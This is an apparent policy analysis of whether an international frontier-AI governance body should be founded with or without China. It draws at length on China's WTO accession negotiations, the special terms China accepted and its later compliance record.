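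Trust among allies has limits, though. Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to that project, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Japan or the Netherlands might reasonably want firmer guarantees this time. A body that only set testing standards would need much less trust, so the risk of espionage would be a weaker reason for leaving China out of it.

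The claim that an allied project would alarm rivals less than an American one rests partly on the information that partners would need. Belfield argues that a joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run would start, how long it would last, and what computing power and data it would use. It could share some of this with China, along with edited results of safety tests. Investment would also grow in visible stages, which would make a secret project of similar size harder to hide.

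This reassurance may not be worth much to Beijing. Belfield expects the American government to make the main decisions and to consult allies without giving them formal votes. Allies could object or withdraw, but they might not be able to stop a decision in time. A coalition with joint military functions, such as the one Amodei proposed in June, could look more threatening than an American laboratory. Belfield also compares an allied project with a national or private one, not with a body that China helped to found. Belfield's plan would leave China outside permanently, and agreements with adversaries would come last and resemble arms control treaties more than membership.

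### Objections to a founding without China

Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute in June 2026, argued that Amodei's coalition would lack legitimacy because states are expected to comply only with rules they helped shape. Ryan also argued that it would lack visibility, because inspectors need access to wherever the dangers are, including countries the founders do not trust. Ryan prefers the precedents of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which included rivals as well as friends. Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly begin a process on verifying frontier AI, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks have a central role in setting the standards.

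Legitimacy matters in practice because a government that considers the rules unfair has an easy excuse for refusing inspections. But wide participation does not guarantee fairness or agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets some states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others, and Belfield expects critics to call an agreement that rationed chips similarly unfair. Ryan describes how negotiations over verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. The collapse is also a reason not to make every safeguard wait for a universal agreement.

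Another worry is that early choices become hard to change. The voting rule that protects a strict standard from later entrants also protects a mistaken one. In the seven-state example, if experience showed that 5 was the right level, the standard would stay at 7 unless some founders changed their minds, because the four lenient states could not pass a cut alone. AI rules are likely to need frequent correction, because better algorithms keep raising what developers can achieve below any given compute threshold.

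The founders could reduce this problem by making the technical details easier to change than the basic obligations. For instance, a scientific committee might adjust the threshold for testing, while weakening the duty to test would still need two thirds of the votes. But the line between the two is not clear, because raising the threshold far enough would exempt every model from testing.

Excluding China may also encourage it to build a rival body. But China founded WAICO before any Western-first coalition existed, so inviting it to help found another organisation might not make it give up its own. A coalition that excluded China could still persuade undecided countries that they had to choose between the two organisations.

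The most serious objection is that the models don't fit frontier AI. Downs and colleagues consider a large group in which one lenient state is much like another, and the founders can wait for some to become more willing. In frontier AI, China is the one outsider that nobody can easily replace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but that if both countries paused, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years.

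Each state's preference is fixed in the model, but China's absence could also change what the founders want. Amodei's September plan, for example, would slow American companies only as far as their lead over authoritarian rivals allowed. Suppose the three strict founders want 9, 8 and 7 if their main competitor accepts limits, but only 5, 4 and 3 if it does not. Founding the body without that competitor then produces a standard of 4, which the original seven would have chosen together, but binds four fewer states. Gilligan's model has a similar weakness because outsiders in it pollute the same amount whatever the treaty members do. Gilligan notes that under other assumptions they might pollute more when the members cut back.

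Some rules are worth having even if China ignores them. Protecting models from theft does not make a country fall behind, and neither does a short test for dangerous abilities before release. Founders could adopt these rules first and accept limits on training, which would slow their AI development, only if China accepts them too. Treaties commonly take effect only after enough states have ratified them, so such a condition is not unusual, but it would let China keep the limits from ever taking effect. The case for starting without China is therefore much stronger for security and testing than for slowing AI development.

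### Founding the body with China

Scher and colleagues also begin with a small group, the United States and China, but they choose its members for their importance to AI rather than their enthusiasm for strict rules. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly all the others by using their influence and offering security assistance and access to AI infrastructure, and to impose sanctions where these are not enough.

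Their rules are far stricter than any others described so far. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's treaty would require permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence without large training runs.

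China seems very unlikely to accept controls like these from a body in which it had no power. Joint founding would give China a seat on the council that governs the agreement. Both countries could also use their own intelligence services to check compliance, so neither would have to rely entirely on international inspectors.

But giving China equal power would not make it want strict rules. Suppose two founders prefer rules of strictness 8 and 3, each can block a decision, and they start with no rule, which counts as 0. The more lenient founder would accept 5, which is closer to its preference than 0, but would gain nothing from 6. The two would end up between 3 and 5, well below the 8 that the strict states could have chosen by themselves. Scher and colleagues' limits are plausible only if both governments come to see superintelligence as a grave danger. The researchers acknowledge that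 the political will does not yet exist, and they want a draft ready in case it appears.

They also accept that their plan would give up America's lead in AI, might expose sensitive information during inspections, and could create new opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is more dangerous. Belfield's objection about espionage is weaker here than against a joint project, because two governments can limit training without building models together, although inspectors may still see some things that each would prefer to hide.

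Joint founding would also shift the legitimacy problem rather than solve it, because the United States and China would be asking Japan, the European Union and developing countries to accept severe limits they had no part in writing.

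## What did China have to agree to before it could join the WTO?

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001, almost seven years after the organisation began work. It had applied to the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, in July 1986. In 1994 its negotiators were still refusing any terms they considered discriminatory, but by 2001 China had accepted more special terms than any earlier entrant.

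China had some part in making the rules it later accepted. It took part in the Uruguay Round, the talks from 1986 to 1994 that produced the WTO, and signed the final text. In the early years it kept a low profile, perhaps hoping to get in quickly and with fairly few concessions, according to Raghavan's *China* (1990), a report by a journalist who covered the talks in Geneva. But China was not a GATT member, and GATT's members would decide what it had to concede to get in.

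### How a country joins the WTO

Under Article XII of the WTO's founding treaty, an applicant joins "on terms to be agreed" with the organisation, and the article sets no limits on those terms. The legal scholar Julia Ya Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System*, calls this a loophole because it allows members to impose rules on a newcomer that they do not follow themselves.

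*WTO Accessions*, a US government guide, describes the procedure for joining. Members first agree to set up a working party, which any interested member may join. The applicant submits a description of its trade system and answers questions about it, often over several years. Meanwhile, the working party identifies laws that break WTO rules. The members then write a report and a draft accession protocol, which contain the applicant's promises to change those laws.

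Meanwhile, each member of the working party may bargain separately with the applicant over access to its market. The German foundation FES (2009) explains that the strictest resulting conditions apply to trade with every member. If Japan persuaded an applicant to cut its tariff on cars to 30%, and the United States then obtained 25%, the applicant would charge 25% on cars from all members. Each member can therefore concentrate on the products it cares about and still benefit from the concessions others obtain.

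The applicant does not have the same right to make demands as existing members. Once it joins, it will receive the tariff rates that members have already promised one another, but it cannot require Japan, for example, to lower its rice tariff as a condition of joining. Its main power is to refuse the members' terms and stay out of the WTO.

The treaty allows members to admit an applicant by a two-thirds vote, but in practice they decide by consensus, so even a small member can hold out for a bilateral deal it likes.

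### From the first request to the missed founding deadline

On 10 July 1986, Beijing asked to "resume" China's place in the GATT rather than apply as a new member. The Nationalist government had been a founding member but withdrew in 1950, after losing the civil war and fleeing to Taiwan, and Beijing considered the withdrawal illegal. Existing members did not dispute the word "resume", but they indicated that China would have to negotiate terms and offer concessions like a new applicant, according to *Chinese Move to "Resume" Membership of GATT* (Raghavan, 1986).

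The GATT set up a working party on 4 March 1987. China still had a largely planned economy, which made the negotiations unusual. A lower tariff is worth little to a foreign exporter if a ministry decides what Chinese companies may buy. Members therefore wanted to know how the whole economy worked before they discussed terms.

Negotiators had just begun discussing terms when the Chinese army crushed the pro-democracy protests in Beijing in June 1989. With China's agreement, the working party postponed its July meeting, and a GATT spokesman denied that this was a sanction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GATT Delays Action on China Bid* (1989). The group met again that December and in September 1990, but the United States, Japan and the European Community showed no interest in drafting a protocol.

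The killings were only part of the reason. In 1990, Western delegations also argued that China was increasing state control over imports, and the Europeans noticed that Chinese officials had begun to distinguish "economic reforms" from "market oriented" ones. Raghavan suggested that the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe had made China less useful to the West. Of these problems, a better protocol could have addressed only the complaint about imports.

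Serious talks resumed in October 1992, just after the Communist Party had adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy". The United States and the Europeans asked how such an economy would work in practice, according to *China Working Party Resumes, U.S. and EC Seek More Information* (1992), from the Geneva trade bulletin SUNS. By May 1993, the United States wanted a bilateral agreement with China before it would let the working party draft a protocol, according to participants quoted in SUNS's *China GATT Re-entry Still Seems Long Way Off* (1993).

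GATT members could become original members of the WTO, which was due to open on 1 January 1995, so China tried to settle its GATT status by the end of 1994. Vice-minister Gu Yongjiang told the GATT working party on China in June that founding membership was "of vital importance" to China. Raghavan (1994), in *GATT Working Party on China Resumes*, reports that Gu also tied the timing of China's concessions to its entry as a founder.

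In July the working party's Swiss chairman, Pierre-Louis Girard, circulated a paper listing members' demands. China's negotiator, Long Yongtu, called ten of them unacceptable and "not negotiable". *China Takes Tough Public Stand at GATT* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and New Zealand replied that in that case there was no point in meeting. Both sides kept talking in private.

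The talks made progress that autumn but missed the deadline. At a meeting on 20 December, Girard reported agreement in substance on much of a protocol, including state trading and price controls. Market access was still in dispute. Long complained of "constantly moving targets" and gave banking as an example. China had offered to let foreign banks open in Beijing and ten to twelve provincial capitals, and was then asked to open the entire country. Gu blamed a few members for making excessive demands and announced that China would not carry out the commitments it had offered. The Independent reported that Beijing also accused Washington of breaking a promise of "staunch support".

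According to Raghavan (1994), in *WTO Start-off Without China, but Doors Not Closed*, some GATT participants thought both sides had misjudged the deadline. In their view, China had publicly attached so much importance to founding membership that the United States and others thought it would accept almost any terms and kept raising their demands, which China refused. These participants also thought founding membership had almost no legal value, since original and later members would have the same rights.

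Founding status might have given China one legal advantage. A country may decline to apply the WTO agreement to a newcomer, but it could not normally do this to a fellow GATT member. To avoid losing this option, the United States had persuaded the GATT Council in March 1994 to agree that a member could negotiate tariffs with an applicant and still refuse to apply the agreement to it.

### The bargain with Washington

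China applied to join the WTO on 7 December 1995, and the old working party became a WTO working party. It had already met 20 times, and its final report lists 18 more meetings. None of these took place between 24 July 1998 and 21 March 2000. During that gap, China and the United States reached the agreement that settled most of the terms.

In April 1999, China's premier, Zhu Rongji, took an offer to Washington that covered farm goods, telecommunications, banking and insurance. President Bill Clinton turned it down, largely because some advisers doubted that Congress would accept the deal. American officials then published their own account of the offer, which exposed Zhu to attack at home from industries and ministries that expected to lose from it. In May, American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended the talks. The two governments resumed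 talks in September and signed an agreement on 15 November.

Congress still had to act before American companies could be sure of the benefits. Under the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1974 law aimed at communist countries, Chinese goods received normal American tariffs only if the president renewed them every year, and Congress could vote to overturn the renewal. WTO members must give each other normal tariffs without conditions. The United States could have let China join and then declined to apply the WTO agreement to it, but American companies would then have lacked the secure right that European and Japanese companies had to concessions won by American negotiators.

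Congress therefore voted on American tariffs, not on whether China could join the WTO. The House of Representatives approved permanent normal trade relations with China by 237 votes to 197 on 24 May 2000, and the Senate followed by 83 to 15 on 19 September. The law would take effect only if the president certified that China's final terms were at least as good as those in its November 1999 agreement with the United States. This made it very hard for China to reopen that agreement in Geneva.

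Qin found that the final protocol copied the rules in the bilateral November agreement almost word for word. Two governments therefore wrote some of the most important terms in a treaty with more than 140 members.

Other members still had demands. The European Union reached a bilateral agreement with China on 19 May 2000, but the two sides did not resolve their remaining issues until 20 June 2001, according to the European Commission's *EU and China hail finalisation of bilateral deal* (2001). Mexico, which feared competition from Chinese factories, was the last to settle, in September 2001. Under the agreement, it could keep its existing anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods for six years.

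The working party on China's accession finished on 17 September 2001, having produced about 800 pages of legal documents. The European Commission's *EU welcomes conclusion of work in Geneva to ensure China's accession* (2001) identifies the terms on which life insurance companies could operate in China as the EU's last open issue. Trade ministers approved China's entry in Doha, Qatar, on 10 November, and China became a member 30 days after accepting the accession protocol.

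### Taiwan's place in the queue

The GATT admitted customs territories as well as states, so Taiwan could apply without claiming to be a country. Its application, under the name "Chinese Taipei", gave Beijing reason to worry that Taiwan would get in first.

In September 1992, members agreed that two working parties would consider China's and Taiwan's applications in parallel, but that the GATT Council would adopt China's protocol before it examined the report on Taiwan, according to the Oireachtas (1994), the Irish parliament. The arrangement also helped China restart its talks, because members agreed to move its application forward if it allowed work on Taiwan's to begin.

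The arrangement delayed Taiwan's entry. Taiwan's negotiations were nearly complete in December 1994, and it finished them about eighteen months before members cleared both applicants in September 2001, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan follows China on WTO membership*. Ministers at Doha approved Taiwan's entry a day after China's, and it became a member on 1 January 2002. China had thus influenced when another applicant could join before China was a member itself.

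### Terms that ordinary members did not face

Qin distinguishes a WTO member's promises to lower tariffs and open particular service industries from its duty to follow rules of conduct. Every applicant expects to make such promises, which differ from country to country, but the rules are meant to be the same for all members. Earlier entrants had signed standard protocols of no more than two pages. China's had eleven pages of main text, nine annexes and 143 binding paragraphs from the working party's report, many of which changed the rules of conduct for China alone.

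Some of these changes made China do more than the normal rules require, and Qin calls them "WTO-plus" obligations. Others let other members restrict Chinese goods more freely. Qin calls these "WTO-minus" because they weakened the ordinary limits on protectionism.

#### Easier ways to restrict Chinese exports

Dumping usually means selling a product abroad for less than its price at home. An importing country that finds dumping may add a duty to cancel the difference. Section 15 of China's accession protocol, the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), allowed investigators to ignore Chinese prices unless the producers clearly showed that market conditions prevailed in their industry.

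Investigators could find dumping where a normal comparison would show none, because they could use prices from another country instead of Chinese ones. Suppose a Chinese bicycle sells for $50 both at home and abroad. Under the ordinary method, there is no dumping. But if a similar bicycle costs $80 in the comparison country, investigators find a gap of $30 and can impose a duty of 60% on the import price. The rationale was that domestic prices can be misleading when the state controls wages, energy or loans. But Chinese companies bore the burden of proof, and the importing country had wide discretion over the comparison. The right to use other methods on this basis was due to expire fifteen years after China joined.

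Section 16 created a special safeguard against Chinese imports for twelve years. A safeguard is a temporary barrier against a sudden rise in imports, even if nobody has traded unfairly. Normally a country has to show "serious injury" to its own industry and restrict imports from all sources. Under Section 16, it could restrict Chinese goods alone, and it had to show only "market disruption", meaning a rapid rise in imports that was, or threatened to be, a significant cause of "material injury". The importing country first had to consult China, but it could act without China's consent after 60 days. If the restriction pushed Chinese goods into a third country's market, that country could limit them too. China could retaliate only if the measure lasted more than two years after a relative rise in imports, or more than three years after an absolute rise.

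A separate safeguard for textiles ran until the end of 2008. The protocol also made it easier to act against subsidies to state-owned companies. Under normal WTO rules, a country can challenge many subsidies only if they favour a specific company or industry. China agreed that a subsidy would count as specific if most of it went to state-owned companies, even if those companies were in different industries. This subsidy rule was permanent, unlike the anti-dumping and safeguard terms, which had end dates.

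#### State companies, prices and technology

China promised that its state-owned companies would buy and sell on commercial grounds, and that its government would not influence their commercial decisions, directly or indirectly, except in ways that WTO rules allow. The GATT already imposed similar duties on enterprises with special trading privileges, but China's promise covered every company that the state owned or had invested in.

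China also agreed to let markets set the prices of traded goods and services, with a short list of exceptions. Qin considers this China's most significant obligation, because the other rules assume that prices respond to supply and demand. No earlier entrant had accepted a continuing duty to run a market economy. Former communist countries had mostly just described the reforms they had already made.

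The commitment on technology was also unusual. Chinese authorities could no longer require a foreign company to hand over technology, do research in China, buy local parts or export its products as a condition of investing or importing. They also could not refuse an investment to protect a domestic competitor. WTO members had failed to agree on a general investment treaty among themselves, so China accepted duties that they had not been willing to accept.

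The promise covered official approvals, and the working party's report added that China would respect companies' freedom of contract. This left a gap, because a Chinese joint-venture partner could ask for technology during business negotiations, and the foreign company might find it hard to prove that an official had required it.

#### Openness and supervision

China also promised a set of legal reforms. It would publish trade laws before enforcing them, give the public time to comment, and answer most questions from governments, companies or individuals within 30 days. It would always let people affected by an official trade decision appeal to a court. WTO rules excuse members from some judicial review duties that do not fit their legal systems, but China's protocol contained no such exception. China also had to set up a channel for complaints about local officials who applied trade rules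 unevenly, a requirement no other entrant had faced.

At least one of China's promises was barely practical. It had to translate every trade law and regulation, including local ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of the rule taking effect. More than twenty national bodies, as well as the provinces, could make rules, and Qin thought China would almost certainly fall short.

The United States insisted on a special review to check that China kept these commitments. Sixteen WTO bodies and then the General Council, which runs the organisation between ministers' meetings, would examine China's compliance every year for eight years and again in the tenth. These reviews could lead to formal recommendations, and other members could use what they learned in legal disputes. Ordinary trade reviews aim to make policies better understood, and countries cannot use them to enforce obligations.

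Qin's main objection is that members never explained why China needed separate rules. The price commitments made sense for an economy leaving central planning, but many developing countries with weak courts and unclear regulations did not face the same demands. Investment had little to do with existing WTO rules. Qin concludes that China was treated differently mainly because its market and exports mattered so much, and warns that rules aimed at a single member create different classes of membership. Other members avoided any such burden by recording in the working party's report that these commitments applied only to China.

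The size of China's economy is a fair reason for part of the difference, because hidden subsidies in a small planned economy would not have had much effect on world markets. But size is a poor justification for a duty such as translation, and it was also why large importers wanted extra protection from Chinese competition.

### What China managed to change

Long's list from July 1994 shows which demands China resisted most strongly, and the final terms show what became of them.

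| Demand China rejected in 1994 | Result in 2001 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| A special safeguard against Chinese goods | Accepted | Twelve years |
| An end to trade-related investment restrictions on entry | Accepted | No transition period, and a ban on requiring technology transfer |
| Intellectual property rules within one year | Accepted | The five-year transition for developing countries had already run out |
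| An end to all price controls | Softened | Exceptions including tobacco, medicines, grain and education |
| No duties on any exports | Softened | Exceptions for listed goods |
| Membership of optional agreements on government procurement and aircraft | Softened | An intention to join on procurement, with no date, and limited duties on aircraft |
| Unconditional equal treatment for foreign service companies | Largely dropped | Limits set out industry by industry |
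| A special review in place of normal dispute settlement | Dropped | A special review, with normal dispute settlement kept |

The last change was probably the most valuable. If the working party had judged all disputes about China, China's trading partners would have been both complainants and judges. Under normal dispute settlement, an independent panel would decide, and China could bring its own cases.

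The protocol also gave China end dates that did not depend on anyone's opinion of its economy. In June 1994 its partners had discussed safeguards that would last until China had completely become a market economy, which they might never have agreed it had done. An industry could also escape the special anti-dumping method early if it met the importing country's market tests.

China and the WTO's members never agreed on whether China was a developing country. China continued to claim the status, and members decided case by case whether it could use the easier terms that normally came with it. On farm subsidies, China accepted a ceiling of 8.5% of the value of production, between the 10% allowed for most developing countries and the 5% allowed for rich ones.

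It is hard to know how much credit Chinese negotiators deserve. Several delegations described the demands in Girard's paper as "maximalist", so members had probably expected to give up some of them. Delay also worked against China in places, because the protocol treated many WTO deadlines as if China had joined in 1995. Transition periods that China had fought to keep in 1994 had therefore expired by the time it entered. China also eventually promised to remove geographical limits on foreign banks' local-currency business within five years, although Long had ridiculed the idea of opening the whole country.

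### Why did China accept?

China already had a good deal of access to foreign markets, which is the most obvious reason to join the WTO. Its exports rose sevenfold while it was outside the GATT and the WTO, from $27.3 billion in 1985 to $194.9 billion in 1999. Other countries generally gave Chinese goods normal tariffs under bilateral arrangements.

Those arrangements were less secure than membership. Until 1994 the Clinton administration had linked the yearly renewal of normal American tariffs to human rights, and Congress could still have ended those tariffs in any later year. It never did, but a foreign company deciding whether to build an export factory in China had to consider the risk. Membership alone would not have removed that risk, since the United States could have refused to apply the WTO agreement to China. But only an agreement on entry was likely to persuade Congress to give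 up the yearly vote.

Many Chinese leaders also wanted outside pressure for reform. Chinese delegates told the working party that joining fitted the country's aim of building a socialist market economy. Such statements are weak evidence, because an applicant has an incentive to say what members want to hear. In 1994 Gu had insisted that China would continue reform on its own timetable whether or not it joined.

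Much of China's accession protocol strengthened the central government against provinces, ministries and state companies that had resisted change. For instance, Beijing agreed to cancel local rules that broke WTO obligations, and could tell local officials that foreign governments might bring a case if those rules stayed in place. In 1994 Chinese officials privately said that they could not improve their offers until they had consulted the ministries and companies affected. For leaders facing such resistance, a treaty had advantages over an ordinary domestic law because future governments would find it harder to reverse.

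But China probably accepted the special safeguard and much of section 15 in exchange for secure access. A wish for reform cannot explain the safeguard, which punished successful exporters however well they followed market principles. It also doesn't explain much of section 15, although the chance of ending the special method early gave companies some reason to show that they operated in a real market.

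Status also mattered to China, which sought it in ways that required little sacrifice from other members. It insisted on "resuming" its place, on being called a developing country and on entering before Taiwan. The protocol's preamble records that China was an original party to the GATT, although it joined the WTO as a new member. China's refusal to settle in December 1994, when founding membership was still available, shows that it would not accept just any terms for the sake of status. It kept negotiating for seven years after that chance had passed.

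Beijing's priorities had changed by 1999. Zhu, who became premier in 1998, was closing or restructuring thousands of state-owned companies, and the Asian financial crisis had weakened demand for exports and shown the dangers of badly run banks. The United States still demanded the special safeguard that China had called discriminatory five years earlier. China accepted it because its leaders now valued secure trade and faster reform more than equal treatment.

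## Did the WTO terms work, and do their lessons carry over to AI?

China kept most of the WTO promises that foreign governments could check at customs or in its written laws. It changed far less where a promise depended on how officials, state banks and state-owned companies used their influence. People who disagree about whether China's accession succeeded often have different promises in mind.

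### Tariffs, services and laws

China cut its tariffs on schedule and later cut them further. The 2001 and 2010 figures in the table below come from the State Council Information Office's *China and the World Trade Organization* (2018), the Chinese government's own account of its membership. The 2022 figures come from the WTO.

| Average tariff | 2001 | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods | 15.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
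| Manufactured goods (all non-farm goods in 2022) | 14.8% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Farm goods | 23.2% | 15.2% | 13.9% |

China's WTO commitments allowed an average tariff of 10% in 2022, so it made the last cuts by choice. These averages count every product equally. Weighted by import value, the average tariff China charged in 2022 was 3.2%, largely because about 60% of its non-farm imports entered duty-free.

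Some industries faced much more competition. China lowered its tariff on cars from 100% to 25% by July 2006, and its imports of cars with mid-sized engines grew from $890 million in 2001 to $37.9 billion in 2017. It also promised to open 100 of 160 types of services, and says it had done so by 2007. The legal work covered 2,300 central laws and regulations and 190,000 local policies and rules.

Eighteen years after China joined, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, broadly agreed. It found that China had largely kept its promises to open its economy, though these covered only parts of it. But membership did not guarantee low tariffs for everyone. As the trade war with Washington grew, China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8% in 2018 to 20.1%.

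### The disputes China lost

The Chinese government counted 27 disputes that other members had brought against China by April 2018, 23 of which had ended. No complainant had asked for permission to retaliate, the WTO's last resort against a member that loses a case and does not comply.

*China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) lists 12 litigated matters and what China did about each. In one, China had charged 25% on imported car parts that would make up a complete vehicle, instead of its normal 10% tariff on parts. The WTO adopted a ruling against the charge in January 2009, and China repealed the charge by the end of August. The Cato Institute, the free-market think tank where Lester and Zhu worked, found no case in which China had simply ignored a ruling. But the United States had not complied in a case that Brazil brought over cotton subsidies, and the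 European Union still banned hormone-treated meat after losing to the United States and Canada. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* cites evidence that the system gets countries to comply in most cases, so China's record is fairly ordinary.

Webster (2013) agrees that China has a strong record of implementing rulings, but argues in *Paper Compliance* that much of this compliance exists only on paper, since a government can amend a law without changing what happens in practice. In 2012, for example, a WTO panel ruled that China was wrongly restricting foreign card payment companies. China changed its rules, but American Express did not receive a licence to process payments in Chinese currency until 2020.

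A good record of complying with rulings is also weak evidence about practices that nobody has challenged. In *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?*, Lester (2019) considers China's response to rulings reasonably good but treats its overall compliance as a separate question, which is much harder to answer. WTO remedies also apply only to the future, so a country that withdraws an illegal measure after losing a case normally faces no penalty for the years it was in force.

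### Reviews, dumping and procurement

The special yearly reviews of China's compliance achieved little. China provided information but generally refused to answer other members' questions in writing, arguing that its accession protocol did not require it to. The General Council could make recommendations, but only by consensus, so China, as a member, could block them. The reviews ended in 2011 without producing any recommendations.

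Members also fought over section 15 of the protocol, which had let dumping investigators ignore Chinese prices. One of its clauses expired on 11 December 2016, and the next day China opened a case, DS516, against the European Union. China argued that investigators now had to treat Chinese prices like anyone else's. The EU and the United States argued that only the burden of proof had changed. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) also told the panel, in *European Union* (2018), that governments had long had the authority to reject prices that markets did not set, whatever the protocol allowed.

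The EU changed its law while the case was under way. From December 2017, its investigators could set aside prices in any country where they found "significant distortions" caused by the state, and the European Commission's first report on such distortions was about China. The new law formally applied to every country, but it kept much of the old treatment of China.

China lost an interim ruling in its WTO dispute with the EU in 2019, according to antidumping.vn's *China lets WTO dispute against EU lapse after losing interim ruling* (2020). Agence Europe's *Beijing does not wish to conclude its dispute against previous EU anti-dumping* reported that China asked the WTO to suspend the case that June. A panel loses its authority after a year's suspension, and this one lapsed on 15 June 2020 without a final ruling. China had won a fixed end date in 2001, but the date gave China much less than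 it seemed to because the two sides had never agreed on what would happen afterwards.

Government procurement is the clearest unfinished promise. China said on entry that it intended to join the WTO's optional agreement on government purchases, and it applied in 2007, but it had still not joined by December 2025. Grier's *WTO Procurement Agreement Modest Developments in 2025* (2025) notes that China's last market access offer dated from 2019, and that one obstacle had been its insistence on transitional measures reserved for developing countries. The European Union has complained about the slow progress, while Chinese finance officials have blamed excessive requests from existing members. In June 2026 China's legislature began work on a revised procurement law that would change which purchases the law covers, according to Xinhua's *Draft revision to China's government procurement law submitted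 for deliberation* (2026). The revision could make a better offer possible.

China had removed one obstacle in September 2025 by announcing that it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Grier called this significant because China indicated that its next procurement offer would reflect it, and the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, praised the decision. But China kept the special treatment it already had and still called itself a developing country, a label that Washington had long wanted it to give up.

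### Why do experts disagree about the result?

The economist Nicholas Lardy's *Integrating China into the Global Economy* (2002), one of the more favourable readings, showed that China had already opened a great deal before it joined, and expected its commitments to expose protected farms, banks and state companies to more competition. Trade did move away from state companies, with the share handled by private and foreign-invested firms rising from 57.5% in 2001 to 83.7% in 2017, according to the State Council Information Office. But Lardy's later book, *The State Strikes Back* (2019), found that the state had regained ground under Xi Jinping, partly because banks favoured state-owned companies. The treaty had helped reformers while they were in charge, but it did not stop later leaders from changing direction.

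Mark Wu, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* (2016) that WTO rules could deal with many complaints about China but did not fit the structure of its economy. The rules treat governments and companies as separate. In China the Communist Party appoints the heads of large state companies, the state owns the main banks, and many private firms have close ties to officials, so it is often unclear whether a cheap loan or a low steel price is a government subsidy or a business decision. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that majority state ownership was not enough to make a company a "public body". An importing country also had to show that the company exercised government authority, which is hard to prove when instructions are informal.

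Petros Mavroidis and André Sapir, in *China and the WTO* (2021), put more of the blame on the existing members. The countries that created the trading system were mostly market economies that never wrote down everything they expected of one another, and they assumed China would come to behave as they did. Mavroidis and Sapir recommend turning those assumptions into explicit rules on state-owned companies and forced technology transfer, and negotiating them with China instead of relying on tariffs. Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018) similarly wanted the United States to bring more cases with its allies where WTO rules already applied, and to write new rules with them where the existing ones were weak, as with state-owned companies.

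USTR judges the bargain a failure. In January 2018 it concluded that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry on terms that did not produce a market economy. Under a later administration, Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, similarly described China as still having "a state-directed, non-market approach" when USTR (2025) released its report on China's 23rd year of membership. The latest edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), lists concerns including industrial plans, subsidies, technology transfer and the translation of trade rules. Qin had predicted that China would almost certainly fail to meet its duty to translate those rules.

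USTR is not a neutral judge, since it argues America's side in these disputes. China has responded since 2023 with its own yearly report on American compliance, and in the 2025 edition its commerce ministry complained of trade bullying and double standards in industrial policy (MOFCOM, 2025). But USTR is right in its central complaint that the state remains far more powerful in China's economy than American officials had hoped.

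Much of that disappointment concerns things China never clearly promised. It agreed to let markets set most prices and to keep officials out of state companies' commercial decisions, and there is good reason to think it often broke the second promise. It did not agree to sell those companies, abandon industrial planning or limit the Party's role. Mavroidis and Sapir therefore explain more of the record than USTR does. The written terms worked fairly well where they were precise, and the founders of an AI body could not expect unwritten terms to work better.

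### What can the founders offer, and does China need it?

WTO members also benefited from what they offered China. Lower tariffs gave their consumers cheaper goods, and their exporters gained a huge new market, so American companies lobbied Congress hard for the deal. The founders of an AI body can offer something more valuable, access to advanced chips, but they have more reason to withhold it. A chip that helps a Chinese company train a model may also help China's armed forces, so the founders would see some of what they gave as a loss to themselves. Chipmakers would welcome the sales, but defence officials and AI companies such as Anthropic would probably resist them.

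*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay by the student Charlie Andrade in China Focus, draws on the political scientist William Norris to set out three conditions for economic pressure to work. The target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does. It must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. And the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls against China met none of these conditions.

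When China negotiated its WTO accession, it needed secure access to the American market more than the United States needed access to China's, no other market was as large, and leaders such as Zhu Rongji already wanted many of the reforms. An AI coalition would probably also offer something China couldn't easily get elsewhere for a while, because the best chips are hard to replace. But it is doubtful that China would need the coalition more than the coalition needed China. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, by Andrade's figures, and in 2025 it showed that it was willing to restrict exports of them. Whether Chinese leaders would want the changes a coalition asked for depends on the terms. A duty to test models might suit Chinese regulators, who according to Andrade issued as many national AI safety standards in six months of 2025 as they had from 2022 to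 2024. A permanent limit on China's capabilities would threaten a goal its leaders consider vital.

### Would anyone notice a broken promise?

Governments learned of many violations from exporters. A company that pays a 25% tariff at a Chinese port instead of 10% notices at once, has the invoice to prove it and wants the money back. Governments learned much less about informal pressure to hand over technology, because foreign companies often feared losing their business in China if they complained.

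AI compliance looks more like that second problem. If a Chinese developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities, no foreign company would receive a bill, and most of the people who knew would work for the developer or the state. A limit on training is somewhat easier to check, because large runs need large data centres, but a data centre's power supply does not show what it is running.

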